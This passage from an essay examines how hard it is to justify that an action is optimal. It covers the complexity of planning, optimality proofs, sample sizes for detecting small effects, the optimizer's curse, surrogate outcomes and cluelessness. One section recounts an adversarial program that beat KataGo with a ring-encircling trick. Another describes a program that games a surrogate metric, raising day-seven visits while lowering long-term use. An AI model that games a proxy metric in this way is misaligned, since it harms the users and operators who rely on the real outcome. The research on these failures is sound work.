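If the agent can always see which state it is in, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this problem is P-complete, so dividing the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up greatly. They also proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. A doctor, for example, sees test results but not the disease. Her best action may depend on every result so far, and 20 tests with two possible results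 each can produce over a million different histories.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that the polynomial-time result for fully observed processes applies when the input lists every state explicitly. A doctor might instead record 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient, which fit on one page but allow more than a billion states. A method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is then exponential in the number of facts. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that for some very compact descriptions, it is provably impossible to compute the best policy in polynomial time.

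An agent could limit itself to policies short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* studies this restriction for partly observed processes that run for a fixed number of steps. The restriction makes the problem easier than PSPACE-complete, but finding the best small policy is still thought to be harder than the problems in NP. Even calculating the expected reward of one given small policy is hard in general, so the agent loses the easy scoring that the oracle provided and is poorly placed to compare policies.

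The problem can become undecidable when there is no fixed end date. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, considered agents that have only probabilistic information about the state and act over an infinite or indefinite period. No program can correctly determine, for every such agent and environment, whether any plan would succeed with a probability above 90%.

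Some individual cases can still be answered, and a planner may be able to show that its policy is nearly optimal. Many objectives discount later rewards, for example by multiplying a reward t steps away by 0.9ᵗ. If no single reward exceeds 1, all rewards after the first hundred steps are then worth less than 0.0003 in total. A planner can ignore them and solve the hundred-step problem to get a very nearly optimal policy, even though no program can always decide whether the best policy's value exceeds an exact threshold. A planner can't justify stopping this way if its objective counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live.

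### A planner that ignores most of the world

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) describes a planner that does not have to examine every state. It uses a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. From its current state, the planner simulates each available action a set number of times, then does the same from each resulting state, down to a chosen depth. It then works backwards, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the best action at each state, until it has an estimated value for every action it could take now. It performs the action with the highest estimate and repeats the process from the state it reaches.

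They proved that the resulting policy is within any stated distance of the best, and that the time needed for each decision doesn't depend on the number of states, which could be infinite. This works because the planner only needs a good estimate of the average value of the states each action might lead to, and a modest sample can provide that even if it misses nearly all of them.

The amount of computation depends instead on how far ahead the planner has to look. With k actions, C samples of each and a depth of H steps, it is roughly (kC)ᴴ. With two actions and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 3.2 million samples, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 10 trillion. Suppose there are two actions, rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount of 0.9 per step, so the total is at most 10. The formula for guaranteeing a result within 1 point of the best then gives a depth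 of 79 and more than 50 billion samples per action at each state. The resulting bound on the running time has more than 800 digits.

Practical versions use much smaller samples and lose the guarantee. A better algorithm might keep the guarantee with far fewer samples, but Kearns and colleagues show that some exponential dependence on the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. For example, suppose an agent turns left or right 30 times, and just one of the billion or so possible sequences ends in a reward. If nothing along the way indicates which one it is, the agent can only find it by trying them. Planning for delayed consequences therefore takes a lot of computation even with a perfect simulator, unless something observable early on helps predict what happens later.

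### Proving that nothing better exists

Suppose a courier has found a delivery route 102 km long. The courier can prove that a route of 102 km or less exists by showing this one and adding up the distances. If no shorter route exists, the courier can't prove that by showing a single route, because the claim is about every possible route. No known kind of proof for such claims is always short enough to check quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

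Ethical theories that tell agents to maximise have the same feature. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, cite an analysis of how hard it is to check whether a given plan is morally permissible. Under a rule that judges the actions themselves, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Under utilitarianism, the check is PSPACE-complete. (An earlier analysis had found that both kinds of theory can require exponential time, so the result depends on how one formalises them.)

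The courier doesn't always have to examine every route, though. She can look for a lower bound, a length that no route can beat. Suppose she has to visit four places, A, B, C and D, and return to where she started. The distances are 10 km from A to B, 12 from B to C, 11 from C to D, 13 from D to A, 20 from A to C and 21 from B to D. Any round trip uses two roads at each place, one to arrive and one to leave. The two shortest roads add up to 23 km at A, 22 at B, 23 at C and 24 at D, which makes 92 km. Adding up the roads at each place counts every road in a trip twice, once at each end, so no round trip can be shorter than half of 92 km, or 46 km. The trip from A to B to C to D and back to A is exactly 46 km long, so the courier has proved that it is the shortest without measuring any of the others.

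The bound and the trip together make a certificate of optimality, a proof that anyone can check without repeating the search. Usually, though, the bound is lower than the length of the best known route. If that route is 102 km and the bound is 100 km, the shortest route is between 100 and 102 km long. The courier can then say that her route is at most 2% longer than the shortest, and it may be the shortest. With a weaker bound of 80 km, she could say only that the same route is at most 27.5% longer, because the gap depends on the quality of the bound as well as the quality of the route.

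To close the gap, a program can split the problem into cases, such as routes that use the road from A to B and routes that don't, and find a lower bound on the route length in each. If every route in one case is at least 103 km long, the program can discard them all. It then splits the remaining cases. If all distances are whole numbers of kilometres, it can stop when the bound passes 101 km, since no route can be between 101 and 102 km long. This method is often very fast, but in the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially.

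### What the largest proofs cost

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. In 2006 David Applegate, William Cook and their colleagues nevertheless proved that they had the shortest tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits. The proof took the equivalent of about 136 years on a single processor of the time. A heuristic program, which searches for good tours without proving anything about them, had already found the shortest tour, so most of this work went into proving that no other tour was shorter. The team later published the data needed to check the proof.

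In 2025 Cook and his colleagues announced a proof for a slightly smaller but more everyday problem, finding the shortest walk around 81,998 bars in South Korea. The walk takes a little over 178 days. The proof shows that no other order of visits is faster, given the walking times from a mapping program. It can't show that those times are right or that every route is still open.

For much larger tours, researchers have settled for proving that a route is close to the shortest. The best known route through 1.9 million towns and other places across the world is about 7.5 million km long. A proven lower bound shows that it is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest route, so a better one could save at most about 3,600 km.

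Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, after a project that began in 1989 and at times used as many as 200 computers. They built tables giving the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions, and then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached those tables. They did not have to examine every position, because proving that one side can force at least a draw requires finding only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The proof therefore gives a way to avoid losing from the usual starting position, but not the best move in every position that might arise.

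These results show that a claim of optimality can be justified for a particular instance of an NP-hard problem. But they all concern small worlds in Savage's sense, unlike most of Jill's decisions.

### Playing well without a proof

Chess is far too large to solve in this way, but programs have long played it better than any human. Endgame tables can be used to test whether a strong program's move is the best one. To build a table, a computer starts with all the positions in which the game is over and works backwards to find the correct result of each earlier position. The tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, which is more than 400 trillion positions.

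In 2021 Rejwana Haque, Ting Han Wei and Martin Müller compared the moves of Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, with tables of perfect play for endings with up to five pieces. The program sometimes turned a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, but it did so less often when it searched further ahead. Engines can also use the tables during play, which makes their choices in those positions effectively proved.

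Like the test record of the program Jill consults, an engine's results against the tables support confidence in a particular move only if the position resembles those tested. They provide little evidence about the engine's moves in a middlegame with 25 pieces, for which no table exists.

In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. Human amateurs could beat their program, yet it won more than 97% of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play.

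KataGo's developers then added positions of this type to its training. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: this added training, repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was excellent evidence that it would beat the next ordinary opponent, but poor evidence that each of its moves was the best available, since a best move has to hold up against any reply, including ones no sensible player had tried. A developer who relies on a track record has to ask whether anyone will deliberately look for the cases it doesn't cover.

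### Are the hard cases the ones that matter?

Stenseke concludes from results like those above that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is plausible if a perfect machine must quickly find the best action in every situation its moral theory covers. But a machine may still be able to justify claiming that it has found the best action in a particular situation. For example, finding the shortest 85,900-point tour was an instance of an NP-hard problem, and its solvers proved that their tour was the shortest.

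Hardness results describe the worst cases, which may be rare. A courier company's actual routing problems may all be ones its software can solve in a few hours. The company doesn't need to know how common the hard cases are to tell whether a particular route has been proved optimal, because it can see whether the software produced a certificate of optimality. It would need to know much more to promise customers in advance that every route will be optimal.

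Problems can also grow in ways that add little computation. Suppose the health department has 1,000 possible measures instead of 20, but only ten of them interact and the effects of the rest simply add up. It can check all 1,024 ways of adopting or rejecting those ten and then consider the other 990 one at a time, for a total of 2,014 questions. Computer scientists call a problem "fixed-parameter tractable" if the explosive part of its running time depends only on a feature such as the number of interacting measures, and not on the problem's overall size. A similar reduction is possible when the department has no oracle and must work out probabilities from a network of causes and effects. Exact calculation is NP-hard for networks in general, but if each event depends only on the one before it, as in a chain, the running time grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

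The department must have grounds for believing that only ten measures interact, or that the causes form a chain. Stenseke points out that the assumptions that make a calculation feasible aren't guaranteed to be true. If the department has overlooked one interaction, the plan it finds by asking 2,014 questions will be best under its mistaken assumptions but may not be best for the actual city.

An agent can save computation by storing its answers. Stenseke and Balkenius ran a small simulation in which programs faced the same ten situations repeatedly. One program tried every action in a situation, then compared all the results again each time the situation came up. Another tried every action but compared the results once and stored the best action as a rule. Both came to choose the best actions, but the second used a twentieth of the resources. The stored rule was justified because the situations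 and their outcomes stayed the same. An agent in a changing world would also have to check that the old answer still applied.

The most common reply is that nobody needs the exact optimum, since approximating it often takes little computation. In the blocks world, for example, a robot can leave alone any block that already has the right blocks beneath it, all the way down to the table. Every other block has to move at least once, and the simple method of putting those blocks on the table and then rebuilding moves each one at most twice. This plan therefore never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves, although finding the minimum is NP-hard.

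Approximation can still take a lot of computation. Stenseke reports that even approximating probabilities in causal networks is NP-hard in general. He also describes the "restless bandit" problem, using the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. The manager has to decide which children to watch, while the others keep changing. In the general version of this problem, it is PSPACE-hard even to tell whether the best policy earns any reward. A program that can't tell whether the best possible reward is zero or positive can't guarantee a result within any fixed percentage of it.

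Stenseke objects that even when an approximation takes little computation, someone still has to justify how far from the best is acceptable. A rigorous guarantee may still allow a very large shortfall. Proving that a plan is within 2% of the best does not show that 2% is close enough.

Even the percentage depends on whether the objective counts people saved or deaths. Suppose 10,000 people will die in the epidemic if the health department does nothing, and the best possible plan would save 9,900 of them. A plan that saves 9,702 people is within 2% of the best. But 298 people die under that plan and 100 under the best one, so if the department had stated its objective as minimising deaths, the plan's result would be nearly three times the minimum.

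## How much evidence does it take when effects are small, spread out and late?

The oracle in the last section supplied the exact value of every outcome. A real agent has to estimate those values, usually from what happened after similar actions in the past. Chance affects these estimates, so the action that looks best in the data may not be the best one. More observations reduce the error, and the number an agent needs depends mainly on how much its options differ in value.

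### Telling two actions apart

Say a health department wants to know which of two reminder letters prevents more sick days from flu. It sends each letter to n randomly chosen people and compares the average number of sick days in the two groups. Let σ be the standard deviation of sick days, which measures how much they vary from person to person, and let d be the true difference in average sick days between the two letters. The observed difference varies by chance from one trial to the next, with a standard error (its typical random error) of σ√(2/n).

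Researchers usually choose n to meet two requirements. If the letters are equally good, the department should have at most a 5% chance of announcing a difference, so it has to ignore any observed difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. If the letters really differ by d, it should have an 80% chance of detecting this, which requires d to be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So d has to be 2.80 standard errors:

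d = 2.80 × σ√(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² × σ²/d² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/d²

Statisticians often round 15.7 up to 16. Because the difference is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

| True difference, in standard deviations | People needed per action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.001 | 15.7 million |

A difference that is tiny for each person can still be large in total. If sick days have a standard deviation of 3 and the better letter saves 0.03 days per person, sending it to everyone in a city of a million people saves 30,000 sick days. The department could detect this difference with 157,000 people per letter. If the same 30,000 days were spread over a country of 10 million, at 0.003 days each, the trial would need 31.4 million people across both letters, more than three times the country's population. The better letter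 would still save as many sick days, but no trial the country could run in one season would reliably identify it.

The formula also assumes that people's results are independent. People who avoid flu also protect their neighbours from it, so the department may have to assign letters to whole neighbourhoods. With 1,000 people in each neighbourhood and a correlation of just 0.01 between neighbours' results, it would need about 11 times as many people, or 1.7 million per letter instead of 157,000.

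The department needs much less evidence if it claims only that its letter has the higher expected value. If it has no prior reason to favour either letter, it should choose the one that did better in the trial, however small the trial was. With 10,000 people per letter and a true difference of 0.01 standard deviations, the better letter will do better in the trial about 76% of the time. The department could justify saying that its choice had the higher expected value given the evidence, while admitting that a larger trial might well reverse the result.

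### More than two actions

Computer scientists study the search for the best of several options under the name "best-arm identification", after the arms of slot machines. The agent can try any option at any time, use the results so far to decide what to try next, and stop when it is ready to name a winner. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved a lower bound on how many observations this takes on average. It applies to any method that has at most a probability δ of naming the wrong option, whatever the true averages are. If results follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation for all K options, and δ is no more than 0.15, the bound is:

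observations ≥ 2σ² × (1/d₂² + 1/d₂² + 1/d₃² + … + 1/d_K²) × ln(1/(2.4δ))

Here d₂ is the gap between the best option and the second best, d₃ is the gap between the best and the third best, and so on. The gap d₂ appears twice because the agent has to try both the best option and the runner-up often enough to tell them apart. Kaufmann and colleagues prove the bound by considering, for each option, a second world in which only that option's results differ, by just enough to change which option is best. A reliable agent must usually give different answers in the two worlds, so it has to try that option often enough to tell which world it is in.

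If an agent is choosing the best of ten letters and the other nine are each worse by 0.01 standard deviations, it needs at least 424,000 observations on average to be right 95% of the time. If only one rival is that close and the other eight are worse by 0.1, the minimum falls to about 88,000. Clearly inferior options take relatively few observations to reject, so most of the evidence goes into separating the best option from its closest rivals.

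Raising confidence takes far fewer extra observations than detecting smaller differences. For two options that differ by d, with standard deviation σ, Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best possible method needs about (8σ²/d²) × ln(1/δ) observations when the chance of error, δ, is very small. If the difference is 0.01 standard deviations, cutting δ to a tenth adds about 184,000 observations. Looking for a difference one-tenth as large multiplies the total by 100.

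The health department in the last section had 20 measures and more than a million ways to combine them. If it could learn about a combination only by trying it, and the best were 0.1 standard deviations better than each of the others, it would need at least 445 million observations, each one an epidemic in one city. The department therefore has to rely on assumptions about how the measures work, as it did when the difficulty was computation.

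If two options are exactly tied for best, the bound is infinite, since no amount of data can show that one of them is better. The usual solution lets the agent name any near-optimal option.

### Twenty-five advertising experiments

Advertising shows how hard it is to measure a diffuse effect, even in favourable conditions. An online advert hardly changes what the average person buys, but it costs so little that a tiny change can make it profitable. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analyses 25 randomised experiments that large American retailers and financial firms ran with Yahoo for a total of $2.8 million. The median campaign lasted two weeks and reached more than a million people. The researchers could link the adverts each person saw to what that person bought, including in the retailers' shops.

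They describe a representative campaign, based on median figures from the retailers, that costs 14 cents per person. People spend an average of $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If half of each sale is gross profit, the adverts have to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. That is 0.0047 standard deviations, so the formula for two actions gives about 721,000 people in each group.

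A trial of that size can only distinguish a 25% return from adverts that do nothing. The retailer presumably also wants to know whether the campaign made money. The campaign breaks even if sales rise by 28 cents and returns 25% if they rise by 35 cents. That 7-cent difference is one-fifth of 35 cents, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people, or about 18 million in each group.

The actual experiments were far too small for this. The median standard error for the return was 26 percentage points, which makes the 95% confidence interval (the range of returns reasonably compatible with the data) about 100 points wide. A firm with an estimated return of 25% could have lost a quarter of its money or made a 76% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. To distinguish a 10% return from breaking even, the median retail experiment would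 have needed to be 61 times larger, and the median experiment on new accounts at financial firms 1,241 times larger. The published version of the study, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), says that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (a person-week is one person observed for one week).

Firms aim adverts at likely customers, so people who see an advert may already be more likely to buy than people who don't. A firm that saves money by comparing these two groups instead of running an experiment can mistake that prior difference for the advert's effect. Lewis and Rao imagine an advert that costs half a cent per person and earns $30 from each additional buyer, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see it were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that prior difference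 is 600 times as large as the break-even effect. Even a prior difference of a tenth of a point would be six times as large. More data of this kind would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. But in other ways, these advertisers had an easier task than most agents trying to measure diffuse effects. They could assign adverts at random to huge numbers of people and see the sales within weeks, and their objective was the profit of a single company.

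### Why the winner disappoints

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average), because chance is likely to have pushed the highest one up. Suppose the department tests several letters that are all equally good. With three letters, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. With ten it will be too high by 1.54, and with 100 by 2.51. If each standard error is 0.01 sick days per person and there are ten letters, the department will overestimate the sick days saved in a city of a million people by about 15,400 on average.

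This is the "optimiser's curse". The excess shrinks as the true values move apart, since the best option then wins on merit more often. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options. If the true values are one standard error apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 standard errors on average. If they are three standard errors apart, it is right 98% of the time and the excess is only 0.07. (Their original paper of 2006 had given 0.22 instead of 0.54, because of an error in a simulation.)

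When the letters are equally good, the curse makes the department too optimistic but does not lead it to a worse letter. It can lead to worse choices when some estimates are less precise than others. Suppose the department can fund either an established programme, with a true benefit of 10 estimated with a standard error of 1, or one of ten speculative programmes, each with a true benefit of 5 estimated with a standard error of 5. The highest of the ten speculative estimates will be 12.7 on average and will beat the established programme's estimate about four times in five, so the department will usually fund a programme that does half as much good. This is a particular concern when comparing short-term and long-term projects, since estimates for long-term projects are usually less precise.

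Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using a prior. If the benefits of programmes like these have an average of m and a standard deviation of τ, and a particular estimate x has a standard error of s, then the corrected estimate is:

m + w × (x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The correction moves every estimate towards the average, and moves imprecise estimates further. With m = 5 and τ = 3, a speculative programme's estimate falls from 12.7 to about 7.0, while an established programme's falls from 10 to 9.5, so the department now chooses the established programme. If the prior and the standard errors are right, the winner's corrected estimate is no longer too high on average, because the correction already accounts for how often high estimates are due to luck.

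The correction depends on an accurate prior. If τ were 10 instead of 3, the speculative programme would have a corrected estimate of about 11.2 and would rank first again. The ranking changes when τ is about 6.6, so the department needs to know how much the true benefits of such programmes vary. If it has results from many similar programmes, it can estimate this from the spread of those results, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and an overlapping article published a year later both used this method. An agent facing a one-off decision has no such collection of results. The correction also does not remove an error that all the estimates share, such as a wrong forecast of the epidemic.

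### Waiting for the outcome

An agent whose actions take effect slowly gets fewer chances to learn from them. A doctor who can tell within a month whether a treatment worked could complete 480 rounds in a 40-year career, using the results of each to improve the next. If the effects take 40 years, she sees the results of only one round, as she retires. She could treat many patients at once, but she still couldn't use their results to decide how to treat the next group.

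More also happens to people in 40 years than in one, so it is harder to tell what an action caused. Suppose a training course raises people's earnings once, by 0.01 standard deviations of a year's earnings. Researchers could detect this after one year with 157,000 people per group. If earnings vary independently from year to year, total earnings over 40 years have 40 times the variance, so detecting the same gain in those totals would take 6.3 million people per group. Waiting does help if the course raises earnings by the same amount every year, because the total gain then grows faster than the random variation.

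The action may also change before the results arrive. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Companies often update a feature while testing it, so a long experiment measures the effect of a series of versions rather than the version now in use. Algorithms that learn from new data change even if nobody edits them, and the mix of users changes as new people join.

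### Errors that grow with the horizon

An agent that can't wait for the outcome can use a model to simulate it. Suppose a clinic models a disease month by month and scores the patient's final health between 0 and 1. The model's probability for any event in the following month is off by at most 0.001. Errors in one month affect the starting point for the next, so they can build up, but results known as simulation lemmas limit the total. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses a version in which the error after H steps is at most H times the error per step, plus any error in scoring the final state.

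If the clinic scores final states correctly, its estimate for a treatment could therefore be wrong by up to 0.012 after a year and 0.48 after 40 years. The estimates for two treatments might be wrong in opposite directions, so the clinic can be sure which treatment is better only if the estimates differ by more than twice the possible error. A difference of 0.03 would be enough for a one-year objective, but a 40-year objective would need a difference of more than 0.96, nearly the whole scale.

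Adding up the errors slightly overstates the total, because a simulated history that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. Allowing for this reduces the possible error after 480 months from 0.48 to about 0.38. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a tighter general bound that also grows more slowly than in proportion to the model's error. But according to *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent can't in general do better than error that grows in proportion to the horizon.

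The error can grow even faster if the agent collects a score at every step instead of once at the end. A longer horizon adds more scores, and later scores are less accurate than earlier ones, so the error in the total can grow with the square of the horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers simulate fewer than ten steps at a time.

These limits describe the worst case. Errors may cancel out, and some processes erase them, as when a patient's temperature returns to normal whatever the model predicted for the fever. But a clinic that relies on either effect needs evidence that it occurs in the disease being treated. The clinic also needs to know the largest monthly error the model can make across all treatments and all states a patient might reach. According to the survey, this maximum is hard to assess in practice.

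### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

The main alternative to waiting is to measure something that happens early and predicts the late outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure tumour size instead of waiting to see how long patients live. Such an early measure is called a "surrogate". *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction.

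The method uses two sets of data. Suppose a school authority has run an experiment with smaller classes and knows how they affected test scores, but wants to know how they will affect graduation years later. It also has older pupils' test scores and graduation records, but not their class sizes. It uses the older records to estimate how scores predict graduation, then applies that estimate to the pupils in the experiment. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each extra point predicts a rise in the graduation rate of 0.5 percentage points for maths and 0.3 for reading, the predicted effect is (4 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) = 2.6 percentage points.

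The prediction is right on average if three conditions hold:

- Unconfoundedness: the authority assigned pupils to small classes at random, or in a way that was as good as random once it accounts for what it knew about them.
- Surrogacy: among pupils with the same scores and background, class size tells us nothing more about who will graduate.
- Comparability: scores predict graduation in the same way for the older pupils and for those in the experiment.

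A well-run experiment meets the first condition by design, but surrogacy is much harder to establish. Smaller classes might also teach children to persist with difficult work, and this could help them graduate without raising their scores. Neither of the authority's two datasets contains both class size and graduation, and Athey and colleagues acknowledge that surrogacy has no testable implications in this situation. The authority has to justify it with other evidence, such as earlier experiments that lasted long enough to record graduation.

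Unmeasured factors can also distort the estimate. Ambitious pupils, for example, may get higher scores and also be more likely to graduate for other reasons. The older records will then make an extra point seem more helpful than it is, and the authority will expect too much from smaller classes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this can happen even if the whole effect of the treatment passes through the surrogates. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a modified method for cases with such unmeasured factors.

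### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme that California had evaluated in four places. For Riverside, they set aside the long-term results. For Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, they kept those results but set aside the information about who had received the training. Using only the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits in Riverside, they came close to the effect the experiment had found over nine years. For employment, the standard error was 35% smaller than with the long-term data, because the method excludes later fluctuations unrelated to the training.

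The method has also worked well for a business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), researchers predicted a treatment's effect on revenue over 18 months. After the first month, their estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that used the surrogate index to choose which customers to target did well, but one based directly on early revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. The index policy's results were similar to those of a policy based on true 18-month revenue, although this comparison had little power to detect a difference.

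Results from development economics are less encouraging. When economists applied the method to nine long-running randomised trials, every version they used underestimated positive long-term effects, by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They suspect that the surrogates missed part of what the programmes did. The standard errors were about half as large as those from the full trials, but this precision doesn't help an agent choose between actions that differ by 0.01 standard deviations if the method's bias may be five times as large, and more data would not remove the bias. The economists suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but that would be risky where unmeasured factors, like the pupils' ambition, push the estimates up.

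The most serious failure is the "surrogate paradox", in which an action improves the surrogate but makes the late outcome worse. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer quality checks, such as those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, users to whom Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

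Most of the experts at the workshop thought that such reversals were rare. In a review of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This is good evidence for a company that makes many similar changes and cares about the next two months. It is weaker evidence about effects over years, partly because companies run few long experiments and choose carefully which ones to continue. The size of an effect can also change over time. In an experiment on the radio service Pandora that lasted nearly two years, the effects of changing the number of adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Estimates of the long-term effects made without using the random assignment were often biased, and sometimes had the wrong direction.

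Sigerson and colleagues also warn that confidence intervals from a surrogate index are often too narrow, because they reflect random error in the data but not the possibility that the surrogacy or comparability assumption is false.

An agent that searches for the action with the best predicted outcome makes these failures more likely. Suppose an app's records show that people who return on the seventh day are 20 percentage points more likely than others to be using it on the sixtieth. A program can raise seventh-day visits by 10 points by sending everyone a notification that day, and it predicts a gain of 2 points on day 60. But people used to return because they liked the app, and many now return because of the notification. If those extra visits don't affect later use and the notification annoys 3% of users into leaving for good, the real effect is a loss of 3 points. Past data had shown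 that the surrogate, seventh-day visits, worked for earlier actions, but the program chose an action for which it didn't. One of the workshop's experts gave a similar example of "metric gaming".

The experts agreed that a company must run at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate index, and that an index works best for actions like those it was tested on. Someone must also have observed the late outcome before. To predict how a new school policy will affect earnings in 40 years, researchers need records of pupils who took similar tests at least 40 years ago, and reasons to think that scores still predict earnings in the same way. Researchers have no such records for effects that will arrive in 200 years.

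## What if some consequences cannot be foreseen at all?

An agent that can't estimate the late effects of its actions might compare only the effects it can predict. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that this would leave out nearly all of an action's effects, a difficulty known as the problem of cluelessness. He imagined a bandit in southern Germany, about a hundred years before Christ, who spares a pregnant woman's life on a whim. The visible result is that two people live. But the woman is a distant ancestor of Hitler, and of a great many other people who would otherwise never have existed. Lenman compared relying on visible effects to choosing one plan for the D-Day landings over another because it would spare a dog a broken leg, with no idea which plan would kill more soldiers.

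### When unknown effects cancel, and when they don't

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many everyday choices are less troubling than this suggests. Helping an old lady across the street, like the walk to the shop for soap, may change which children are born. But for every way helping could lead to a disaster, there is an equally plausible way not helping could. The evidence about unknown effects is the same for both actions, so those effects have the same expected value and cancel out. Greaves called such cases "simple cluelessness".

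This cancelling supports a claim about expected value, but not about actual value. Suppose the visible benefit of helping is 1 point, and the difference between the unknown effects of helping and not helping follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of a million points. Helping then has an expected value 1 point higher, but the chance that it actually turns out better is only about 50.00004%.

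Greaves thought that other choices involve "complex cluelessness". In these, the agent has some reason to think that one action's unknown effects are much better, some reason to think that they are much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. For example, *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) compares giving to the Against Malaria Foundation with giving to Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to sick children. The malaria charity clearly does more good in the short run, but preventing children's deaths may change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations in several ways. The challenge, as Lewis describes it, is that the unknown effects are unlikely to cancel out and will probably matter more than the known ones.

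### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Lenman and Greaves discuss what agents can know about the consequences of the actions open to them, but Hajek doubts that there are such facts to know. Suppose an agent helps an old lady instead of going to the pub. Hajek says it is neither true that the next coin toss would have landed heads if the agent had gone to the pub, nor true that it would have landed tails, since it might have done either. The same applies to which lottery ticket would have won, which sperm would have reached which egg, and how happy the resulting children and their descendants would have been.

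The problem remains even in a world without chance. "Going to the pub" doesn't specify whether the agent arrives 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and that difference could change who is born. The agent could ignore the difference if every way of going to the pub led to a worse total outcome than helping the old lady. Hajek calls this a "forlorn hope", because the possible total outcomes range from wonderful to nightmarish.

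Hajek's view of these hypothetical statements is controversial. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for instance, regards them as indeterminate rather than false, though that doesn't help someone who needs them to be true. If Hajek is right, the claim that an action is in fact best for everyone's welfare over all time is usually not even true.

Expected value avoids this difficulty because it depends on what might happen. Hajek imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin. It is true neither that billions of people would die if he did so nor that they would survive, but a 50% chance of their deaths is terrible in expectation. Hajek also considers a theory that counts only short-term consequences described in general terms, which makes claims about actual value easier to defend. If every way of giving a patient an antibiotic would clear the infection within a month,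 it is true that the antibiotic would cure the patient, whichever lottery ticket would have won.

### DiGiovanni's three premises

In a series of essays called *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni extends complex cluelessness to nearly every choice. He means by "unawareness" that people have never thought of some possible outcomes and conceive of others too coarsely to evaluate them precisely. His argument has three premises:

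1. Normative: to justify preferring an action for its total consequences, an agent needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of itself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give that action the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if the agent's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, it has no grounds to expect the idealised figure to be higher, lower or the same.
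3. Empirical: people's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

He concludes that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other by comparing their total consequences.

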